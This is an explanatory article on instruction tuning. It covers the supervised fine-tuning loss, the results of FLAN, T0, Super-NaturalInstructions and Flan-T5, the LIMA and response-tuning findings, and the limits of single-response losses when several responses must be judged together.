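# Instruction tuning and its limits when several responses must be judged together

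## Instruction-response pairs, and two ways of judging several responses together

Instruction tuning turns a language model that continues text into one that does what a user asks. A developer collects many pairs of instructions and good responses, and trains the model further to make those responses more probable. The tuned model also follows instructions that were not in the collection. Training a model further on given target responses is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and instruction tuning is SFT on a broad mixture of instructions.

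Each instruction-response pair holds one response, and the training loss scores that response by itself. But much of what people want from a model depends on several responses judged together. An editor wants the better of two drafts. A programmer who runs a model twenty times on a hard problem needs only one of the twenty programs to work. It is therefore an open question how well a loss on single responses can train a model to meet these needs, and researchers have developed other training methods for the cases where it falls short.

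### A model as a distribution over responses

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For the text "So long and thanks for", the book's example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the program picks "all", the model then gives 0.77 to "the". The program repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

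The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities along the way, so "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁ to y_T:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The network outputs only next-token probabilities, but multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a given prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. Pretraining, which is next-token prediction on an enormous body of text, produces the first version of that distribution. All later training shifts probability among responses.

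When a model receives the same prompt twice, both runs start from the same text but use fresh random draws. The responses may differ from the first token. Each run then conditions on its own earlier tokens, so the rest of the text diverges too. The first response does not affect the second run unless someone pastes it into the prompt. The samples are therefore statistically independent given the prompt x, and the probability of getting y and then y′ is p(y|x) × p(y′|x).

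How much the samples differ depends on how widely the model spreads its probability, and users can adjust the spread with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example above rises from 0.44 to 0.58, and the probability of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. When T is near zero, the program picks the most probable token at practically every step, so the samples stop differing.

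### What supervised fine-tuning minimises

Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from early work with GPT in which a pretrained model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, output "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since a page with one such request may well hold a list of them, but it is useless as a response. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instruction-response pairs, such as a request to translate "No tenía lavandería" followed by "It didn't have a laundry facility." The model still learns by predicting tokens one at a time, but only the response tokens count towards the loss.

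Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, write the objective in its standard form. With θ for the model's weights and D for the set of pairs:

L_SFT(θ) = the mean, over pairs (x, y) in D, of −log p_θ(y|x)

This is the same cross-entropy loss that pretraining uses (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). If the model gives the target response a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.4 the loss is 0.92 (in natural logarithms), and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the loss splits into one term per token, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the demonstrated token more probable in its place.

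To say what the model ends up as, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions* give as

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes y, of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y))

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order of P and Q matters because P supplies the weights in the sum. Suppose people say "heads" half the time when asked to call a coin toss, while a model says it with probability 0.9. Then KL(people‖model) is 0.51 and KL(model‖people) is 0.37. If the model never said "tails", the first figure would be infinite and the second would be 0.69.

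Over a large set of demonstrations, the SFT loss equals the entropy (unpredictability) of the demonstrators' distribution plus KL(demonstrators‖model). Changing the model can't reduce the entropy, so minimising the loss fits the model to the distribution of the demonstrations. A model trained on enough of those coin calls would say "heads" about half the time.

SFT is usually the first of several stages after pretraining, which developers call post-training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three steps for the version that reasons at length: SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on automatic checks of sampled answers.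 They report gains at each step. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a longer pipeline for the larger of its two models. It adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically uses a reward model trained on comparisons to score each response, and ends by distilling several specialist teachers into one model. The smaller model gets only SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that SFT is put first because a fine-tuned model already produces plausible responses, so the comparisons that follow can concern real differences. He adds that not every preference objective requires this order, and some developers depart from it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes applying SFT after reinforcement learning for three of its model sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps fine-tuning followed by reinforcement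 learning for its specialist models, but replaces the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the developers' previous recipe with on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities on it.

### Comparative and collective criteria

The stages after SFT typically work with several responses to the same prompt. The responses being judged are called candidates, and "judging them together" can mean two different things.

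A comparative criterion ranks responses against one another. In Raschka's example, two responses correctly explain gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The user asked for two sentences, so the two-sentence response beats the one that runs to a page. The ranking is only relative, so the winner can still be wrong. Jurafsky and Martin show this with an item, adapted from a well-known preference dataset, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes." The chosen answer admits ignorance, then falsely asserts that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

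Annotators can judge more than two candidates at once. Ranking all N candidates gives N(N−1)/2 pairwise preferences, while picking only the best gives N−1, because the others aren't ranked against each other. With four candidates, a full ranking gives six preferences and a single pick gives three.

A collective criterion applies to a set of responses as a whole. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for a random integer from 0 to 9. Any single digit is as good an answer as any other, but if ten samples all come out as 7, something has gone wrong, because a fair generator would produce ten 7s only about once in ten billion attempts.

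The user cares about the distribution from which the digits are drawn, and a set of ten is evidence about that distribution. Ten different digits in ten draws are also rare under a fair generator, occurring about once in 2,800 attempts. On average, ten draws produce between six and seven distinct digits. Other requests call for variety itself. Wang and colleagues compare two lists of ideas for improving urban transport, one covering buses, bicycles and car-free zones and the other narrower, with mostly technological fixes. They also consider pictures of "a software engineer", where a man and a woman are equally good answers and a long run of men is a biased set.

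Some criteria for a set of responses can be checked by scoring each response separately. For example, to check whether a set contains a right answer, we can mark each response right or wrong and see whether at least one is right. Variety and balance can't be checked this way, because scoring a response by itself doesn't show whether the others resemble it.

Models do fail to produce random numbers, though how badly depends on the set-up. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), models chose from 100 possible values, and at the lowest temperature Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, both since superseded, each gave the same value every time. This result is weak evidence on its own because the lowest temperature was 0.1, which raises every next-token probability to the tenth power, so a token that was twice as probable as its rival becomes about a thousand times as probable. The stronger evidence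 is that the models kept returning to the same few values regardless of temperature.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar biases, including one toward 42, which probably reflects how often that number appears in training text. It also reports that sufficiently strong models do much better when they run code or work through the steps of a pseudo-random number generator in writing. So the weakness lies in drawing the number directly from the model's own distribution. Using code can still fail, because programmers commonly fix a generator's starting value, or seed, so that others can reproduce their results. A model that follows this convention will get the same "random" number on every run, even though each program looks correct on its own.

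### Four candidates for one prompt

A small made-up example lets us calculate both kinds of criterion exactly. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, ordered from best to worst by true quality, and a model gives them the following probabilities.

| Candidate | True rank | Model's probability | Cost as an SFT target (−log p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
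| C | 3 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| D | 4 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

On the comparative criterion, the model's probabilities match the true order in four of the six pairwise comparisons: B over C, B over D, C over D, and A over D. They wrongly rank B and C above A. A user who samples once gets A, the best response, one time in five and B, the second-best, two times in five.

If the user samples twice, the two responses are identical with probability 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.30. The pair B, B comes up with probability 0.16, and the pair A, D, in either order, with probability 0.04. B, B has the better average rank, 2 against 2.5. But if the user will read both responses and keep the better one, A, D is the better pair because it contains the best of the four candidates. It is also more varied. People who agree on how the four candidates rank can therefore still disagree about which pair is better.

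## How instruction tuning improves performance on unseen tasks

In 2021, researchers did not yet know whether training a language model on instructions for some tasks would help it with instructions for others. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did many language tasks well when the prompt held a few solved examples (few-shot prompting), but often did much worse with none (zero-shot). In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model of similar size on tasks phrased as instructions. They then tested the resulting model, FLAN, zero-shot on kinds of task that the training had left out.

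### Holding out whole kinds of task

The researchers sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset, they wrote ten templates by hand. A translation template, for example, puts "Please translate this sentence to French" before the sentence. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews labelled by sentiment also produced requests to write a review. Classification prompts listed the permitted answers. The researchers formatted each training example with a randomly chosen template and otherwise used ordinary SFT.

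A model that does well on new examples from a training dataset may have learned only that dataset, so Wei and colleagues counted a task as unseen only if its whole cluster was held out of training. To test natural language inference, they excluded every inference dataset, and they also excluded the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar. Each cluster under test needed its own fine-tuned model, so FLAN is a family of models fine-tuned from the same 137-billion-parameter model, LaMDA-PT.

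The tuning used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each), or roughly one for every 10,000 of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the pretraining data. The researchers used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset to keep the largest ones from dominating.

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 datasets it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had worked examples. These counts use the template that scored best on a development set, so a single untested instruction should perform somewhat worse. On RTE, an inference dataset, FLAN averaged 78.3% across templates with a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

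GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so FLAN's base model is the fairer comparison. The results below give FLAN's average over templates. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and the others are percentages.

| Dataset | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
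| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| ANLI R1 (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |

On translation and trivia, the base model did about as well as FLAN when the prompt included examples, so instruction tuning mostly removed the need for them. On inference and sentiment, FLAN did much better than the base model did with examples. However, the researchers ran the base model with prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

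FLAN did poorly on tasks phrased as sentence completion. Across seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), it beat its base model on only three. The one large gain was in choosing the ending of a short story, from 79.5% to 92.2%. Some of the losses were small. The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, fell from 57.0% to 56.4%, and the score on the pronoun test Winogrande fell from 68.3% to 67.3%. Wei and colleagues reason that pretraining already teaches a model to finish sentences, so an instruction to do it is redundant.

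The pretraining data might also have contained some of the test questions. The researchers removed test examples that shared runs of about 13 words with the pretraining text and found that scores did not generally fall.

### What the gains depended on

To see whether training on more task clusters helped, Wei and colleagues reserved three clusters for testing and trained on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the reserved clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. They always added clusters in the same order, starting with the ones that had the most tasks, so the experiment can't show which cluster helped most.

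Using four datasets per cluster instead of one also improved the average by almost 10%. Adding templates did very little. The researchers had written ten per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to one wording, and they found it striking that one template worked about as well.

Another possibility was that the instructions themselves did nothing, and that any training on many tasks would have had the same effect. The researchers tested this by removing the instructions from training, in one version leaving only inputs and outputs and in another putting a label such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" in front of each input. Averaged over four held-out clusters, the scores were:

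| Prompts in training | Prompts at test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset names | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset names | Task and dataset names | 47.0 |

The score of 37.3 exaggerates the effect, because that model had not been trained on instructions. The last row is a fairer comparison, since the input format is the same in training and testing, and its score is still 8.2 points below FLAN's. Natural language inference was an exception, where the model with dataset names scored 60.2 and FLAN scored 56.2. Much of that lead came from one dataset with only 56 test examples.

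The last ablation varied model size. Instruction tuning substantially improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 tasks used in tuning might take up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

### Small models turned out to benefit

Later results weakened that explanation. In 2022 Google released Flan-T5, a set of T5 models tuned on a much larger collection of tasks. T5 has one component that processes the prompt and another that generates the response. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tuned T5 models of five sizes, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on random subsets of 8 to 1,836 tasks. It tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that was not part of the training.

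Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised MMLU scores by about the same amount, and only the smallest model peaked before the full 1,836. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, much smaller models should not have gained from hundreds more. Capacity did seem to matter for performance on the training tasks themselves, which peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less.

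Good tuning data could also make up for a large difference in model size. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4% on MMLU with worked examples, against 47.1% for OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed to tuning data alone.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, had already found gains at 3 billion parameters with T0, another model built on T5. They suggested two reasons why their result differed from FLAN's. T5 had first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, which may be better preparation than next-word prediction alone, and their prompts were more varied. They did not test the two reasons separately.

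*SwaFlow* (2026) includes models that, like FLAN, only predict the next token, as a comparison for a different kind of language model. After one pass through Olmo 3's instruction data, the next-token models' multiple-choice accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.6% at 150 million parameters, barely changed at 500 million (55.1% to 54.7%) and rose from 60.4% to 61.4% at 1 billion. The standard errors are about half a point, so the loss at the smallest size is clear and the gain at the largest is modest. Tuning can evidently still hurt a very small model. But in this experiment, which used newer data and a different test from FLAN's, the harm disappeared well below 8 billion parameters.

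### Worked examples in the prompt

Instruction tuning and few-shot prompting can be combined. Wei and colleagues built a few-shot prompt by repeating the zero-shot format. With k worked examples, it reads:

instruct(x₁), y₁, instruct(x₂), y₂, …, instruct(x_k), y_k, instruct(x)

Here instruct(x) is the instruction together with the input x, and each y is a correct response. For translation into French, the prompt would give the instruction, an English sentence and its translation, repeat this for other sentences, and end with the instruction and the sentence to translate. Everything before the model's response counts as prompt, so the SFT loss stays the same. FLAN's few-shot version was trained on prompts in this format, with at most 16 randomly drawn examples. The model still saw examples from a held-out task only at test time.

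The examples improved the average on every cluster of tasks. They helped most where the form of the output is hard to guess from an instruction. On WebNLG, which asks for sentences that express a set of structured facts, overlap with the reference text rose from 50.6 to 68.5. Examples also made the choice of wording matter less. On the small inference dataset CB, the standard deviation between templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4. Scores fell on some individual datasets, such as ANLI R1, which dropped from 47.7% to 44.2%.

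Longpre and colleagues found that training on a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts improved performance in both settings. They had expected a trade-off, particularly in small models, with few-shot training helping few-shot use at the expense of zero-shot use. Making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot improved zero-shot results, and making at least 10% zero-shot improved few-shot results. The best proportion lay anywhere between 10% and 90%, so the exact mix mattered much less than including both formats.

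In their ablation on the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, removing few-shot templates from training lowered MMLU accuracy from 52.4% to 38.7% when the test prompt included examples, and from 50.3% to 47.3% when it included none. However, zero-shot accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, rose slightly, from 26.2% to 27.6%.

Developers still run into this problem. *AutoIndexer* (2026), a paper on models that can write text out of order, reports that after fine-tuning on single instructions with no worked examples, performance dropped on mathematics and programming tests that include several solved problems in the prompt. The developers used about 17% of their final training mix to correct this.

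### More prompts, then many more tasks

T0 appeared within weeks of FLAN and had a similar aim. Sanh and colleagues also used 62 datasets and twelve kinds of task, but they held out four kinds at once and trained a single model on the rest. They invited the research community to write the prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. Contributors could be creative, and one prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posts can be merged.

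T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Sanh and colleagues reported the median over all their prompts rather than the best result, which makes the finding more convincing. Compared with FLAN, which is over ten times its size, T0 did better on two datasets, about the same on two and worse on Winogrande and ANLI. The two datasets on which T0 lost to GPT-3, HellaSwag and Winogrande, were again sentence completions. Removing the instruction from the prompts raised T0's accuracy on HellaSwag from 33.7% to 57.9%, which fits Wei and colleagues' explanation, but made no substantial difference on Winogrande.

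The two projects got different results from varying the wording of prompts. Increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as asking for a question that fits a given answer, raised it on 9. FLAN had gained almost nothing from extra templates. Sanh and colleagues suspect that their prompts differed more from one another than FLAN's did. Another possibility is that FLAN, being much larger, was less likely to overfit to one wording.

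Wang, Mishra and 88 contributors' work is described in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a much larger collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Each task has a full definition, which averages 56.6 words compared with about eight for a FLAN instruction, and most tasks also have examples of both correct and incorrect outputs. The researchers trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, on 757 of the tasks and tested it on 119 English tasks of other types. They excluded any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task.

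The scoring was stricter as well. T0's tests, and FLAN's on classification, compare the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. Tk-Instruct had to write its response freely. ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference response, gave these results on the English tasks:

| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| T5, not instruction-tuned | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
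| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. All the models received a definition and two worked examples. T0 probably scored low because this format is quite unlike the prompts it was trained on. So a model can generalise well to new tasks when the prompt style is familiar and still do badly when the style changes.

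Wang, Mishra and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct with different combinations of training and test prompts. The model scored 45.0 when trained and tested with definitions, and 49.3 when trained and tested with two worked examples. Training on definitions and testing with examples gave only 36.4, and the reverse gave 22.4. Training and testing with both together gave 54.3, and a model trained this way kept most of its performance when the test prompt left out either one. Adding examples of incorrect outputs did not improve on 54.3, and adding explanations of the examples lowered the score.

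As with Flan-T5, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of training tasks. It also rose with the logarithm of model size. More tasks and a larger model could partly substitute for each other. A smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128. Adding examples of each task stopped helping at about 64 per task.

The number of tasks is not all that matters, though. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on four collections and tested each version on MMLU:

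| Collection | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN's 2021 data | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| T0's prompt pool | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Flan Collection | 50.3 | 52.4 |

Super-NaturalInstructions has by far the most tasks of the three older collections, yet it performed worst. Its long definitions may have been poor preparation for short exam questions. The Flan Collection combines the three and adds other sources, tasks with the input and output swapped, and a deliberate weighting of the sources. Removing the swapped tasks lowered zero-shot MMLU accuracy from 50.3% to 41.7% but left performance on the training tasks unchanged. Removing the weighting lowered MMLU accuracy to 45.4%.

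### The gap to direct training

Even the best of these models performed worse than a model trained directly on the test tasks. In Super-NaturalInstructions, a T5 model trained on up to 1,000 examples of each test task scored 12.3 points above Tk-Instruct. Instruction tuning on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between plain T5 and direct training. Tk-Instruct trailed direct training by much more on tasks in other languages, where its multilingual version scored 66.1 and direct training scored 94.0. Human raters assessed the English model more favorably, judging its responses at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases.

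Longpre and colleagues found that on some tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 with no further training beat a plain T5 fine-tuned on the task. When they fine-tuned both models on a single task, Flan-T5 learned faster and ended up more accurate.

Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *InstructDial*, measured the same gap on a task that requires comparing responses. The prompt contains a conversation and four possible replies, and the model must pick the most relevant one. The researchers tuned a 406-million-parameter model on other dialogue tasks, excluding all tasks about evaluating responses. It picked the right reply 66.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GPT-3. Adding 100 examples of the task to the training data raised accuracy to 77.1%, and adding 5,000 raised it to 90.7%.

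Ordinary SFT can therefore train a model to compare candidates when all of them are in the prompt and the target is the name of the best one. The instructions were essential, since a version trained with task names instead scored 23.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The broad instruction tuning that preceded the dialogue tasks also mattered, and without it the model scored only 40.1%.

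### Broad instruction data in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

Collections like FLAN have since moved to an earlier stage of training. Many developers now follow general pretraining with mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, before post-training begins. In the Allen Institute for AI's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), FLAN data makes up 16.6% of a mid-training mix of 50 billion tokens and 11.3% of one of 300 billion. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues cut the share to 5.0% of 100 billion tokens and added 1.1% from a newer instruction set, Tülu 3. That is still five billion tokens of FLAN data, about twenty times what the whole FLAN tuning run used.

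Ettinger and colleagues kept the FLAN instruction data in their mid-training mix because it improved question answering in short trials. Each trial compared a model trained on equal parts web text and a candidate dataset with a model trained on web text alone. The instruction data is meant to prepare the model for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that follows, and they report that models did better after SFT when they had been through the new mid-training. Since the mid-training mix changed in many ways at once, that improvement can't be attributed specifically to the instruction data.

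The SFT stage now uses much more than converted research datasets, but general instructions can still make up most of its data. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes an open Portuguese model whose SFT data contain about 874 million tokens, of which 80.1% are general instruction following, 3.1% mathematics and 0.3% coding. The developers removed examples with a quality score below 4.5 from every category except the general one, which they kept in full.

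Developers have also become more systematic about choosing the proportions of their training data. Longpre and colleagues narrowed down the weights for the Flan Collection by leaving out one source at a time, then chose the final values by intuition. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting instructions into more than 20 subject areas and training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixes. The developers then used curves fitted to the results to choose the final proportions. *FastMix* (2026) automates the search. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and eight kinds of SFT data, it found a mix in 2.2 hours of GPU time, while two earlier methods took more than 115 hours each. The resulting model also outperformed those from the other methods.

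Some developers have dropped the separate instruction-tuning stage. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a 600-million-parameter model whose pretraining text is entirely synthetic and already includes instructions and responses. Its developers also trained two otherwise identical models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational web documents. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers until after SFT on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions. Even then, both trailed the synthetic-data model by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. The synthetic text differed from the web text in much more than its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead came from teaching instruction following early.

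## What the model learns from the pairs

FLAN scored about eight points lower on unseen kinds of task when its training prompts contained task names instead of instructions, so the instructions contribute something, but it is less clear what. A tuned model may have learned to work out what an instruction asks for. Or it may have learned mainly what responses look like, for example that a yes-or-no question gets a one-word answer, with its other abilities coming from pretraining. Several groups have tried to distinguish these explanations by damaging or deleting either the instruction or the response in each pair and measuring how much performance remains.

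### Stripped definitions and false examples

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions. In one experiment, they cut the definition of every classification task down to the list of permitted answers and deleted the definitions of all other tasks, but kept two worked examples in the prompt. Models trained and tested on these prompts did almost as well on unseen tasks as models that had the full definitions, with either 10 or 800 training instances per task.

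A second experiment kept the definition but falsified the worked example. Its input and output had the right form, but the output was wrong for that input. With up to 50 training instances per task, this made almost no difference to performance on test prompts with true examples. At 200 instances, the models trained on true examples did slightly better. Every model, including the one trained on false examples, did worse when the test prompts contained false examples. That model evidently still used the examples in its prompt, an ability it had probably acquired in pretraining.

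Much of the gain from tuning came from learning the answer format. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's outputs on classification tasks were permitted answers, and 12.8% were correct. Training on one instance per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%, but picking a permitted answer at random would score 42.6%. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model did learn something besides the format, though much less than the rise from 12.8% suggests. Format can also distort comparisons between models. T0, which had scored poorly on these tasks, gave a permitted answer only 65% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3% when the researchers restricted it to permitted answers.

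These results don't show that tuned models ignore instructions. Two worked examples often make a task clear, so the definitions may have been redundant. Even then, they helped larger models. Wang, Mishra and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored five points higher with definitions and examples than with examples alone, and Kung and Peng found that simplifying the definitions lowered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score by about three points. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, without training it on their tasks. Its score on free-writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the definitions.

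### A thousand examples

If tuning mostly teaches form, a small number of good examples should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts vary widely, but the responses are all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

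The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, tuning shifts probability toward responses that the pretrained model could already produce but seldom did.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models of the time. They judged LIMA's response at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained on human feedback), 58% with Google's Bard, and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57%. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In ablations on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised an AI judge's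 average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind helped very little.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that perplexity on held-out examples did not track the quality of the model's responses. Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss, the average cross-entropy per token. They therefore chose the final version of the model by hand, using 50 development prompts.

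### Response tuning

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and removed the instructions. In response tuning, as they call it, the researchers replace every instruction in LIMA's data with an empty string and keep only the markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns. The loss becomes

L(θ) = the mean, over responses y in D, of −log p_θ(y | empty prompt)

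No training example now shows which response belongs to which instruction. The model can learn only how good responses are distributed overall.

The researchers applied this to two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and an early OLMo. They included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. An AI judge compared each adapted model with the same model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, with a correction for response length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The table also covers some more unusual adaptations.

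| Adaptation | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning comes close to instruction tuning but consistently performs slightly worse. Some responses begin by restating the instruction, which could reveal it to the model. The researchers estimated that slightly under 10% do this, and the win rate was nearly the same after they rewrote the data to remove most of the restatements.

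Their explanation is that pretrained models already know which responses suit which instructions. To test it, they took pairs at random from the Alpaca training set and checked how often a model satisfies

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is a good response to some other instruction. Guessing would give 50%. The untuned Llama model succeeded 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. So a base model asked for a tiramisu recipe usually gives a tiramisu recipe more probability than, say, a cover letter. It still doesn't produce the recipe, because it gives even more probability to text that is no response at all, such as a request for another recipe. Training on responses in general pushes such text down, and the model's existing sense of relevance does the rest.

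The poems and maths problems in the table show that the responses need not even be suitable ones. A model tuned only on poems still writes ordinary prose when asked for a biography. Chess was the exception, and the chess-tuned models answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues then dispensed with training altogether and multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by those of a small program:

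p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. The program has three rules, which make the response more likely to end as it gets longer, penalise tokens that have already appeared, and raise or lower 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. None of the rules depends on what the user asked, yet the combination won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned Llama model. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10% and 16%.

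### Weighting prompt and response tokens

The usual SFT loss counts only response tokens. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave prompt tokens a weight λ_p and response tokens a weight λ_r:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × the sum, over pairs, of [λ_p × log p_θ(prompt) + λ_r × log p_θ(response | prompt)]

N is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Setting λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1 gives the usual loss, and setting both to 1 treats the pairs like more pretraining text. The researchers tried 35 combinations of weights on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, which took 525 training runs.

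The usual loss did not have the best average over five benchmarks in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best prompt and response weights beat it by a relative 6.55% on average, with gains from under 1% to 20%. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a low to moderate weight on prompts and a moderate to high weight on responses.

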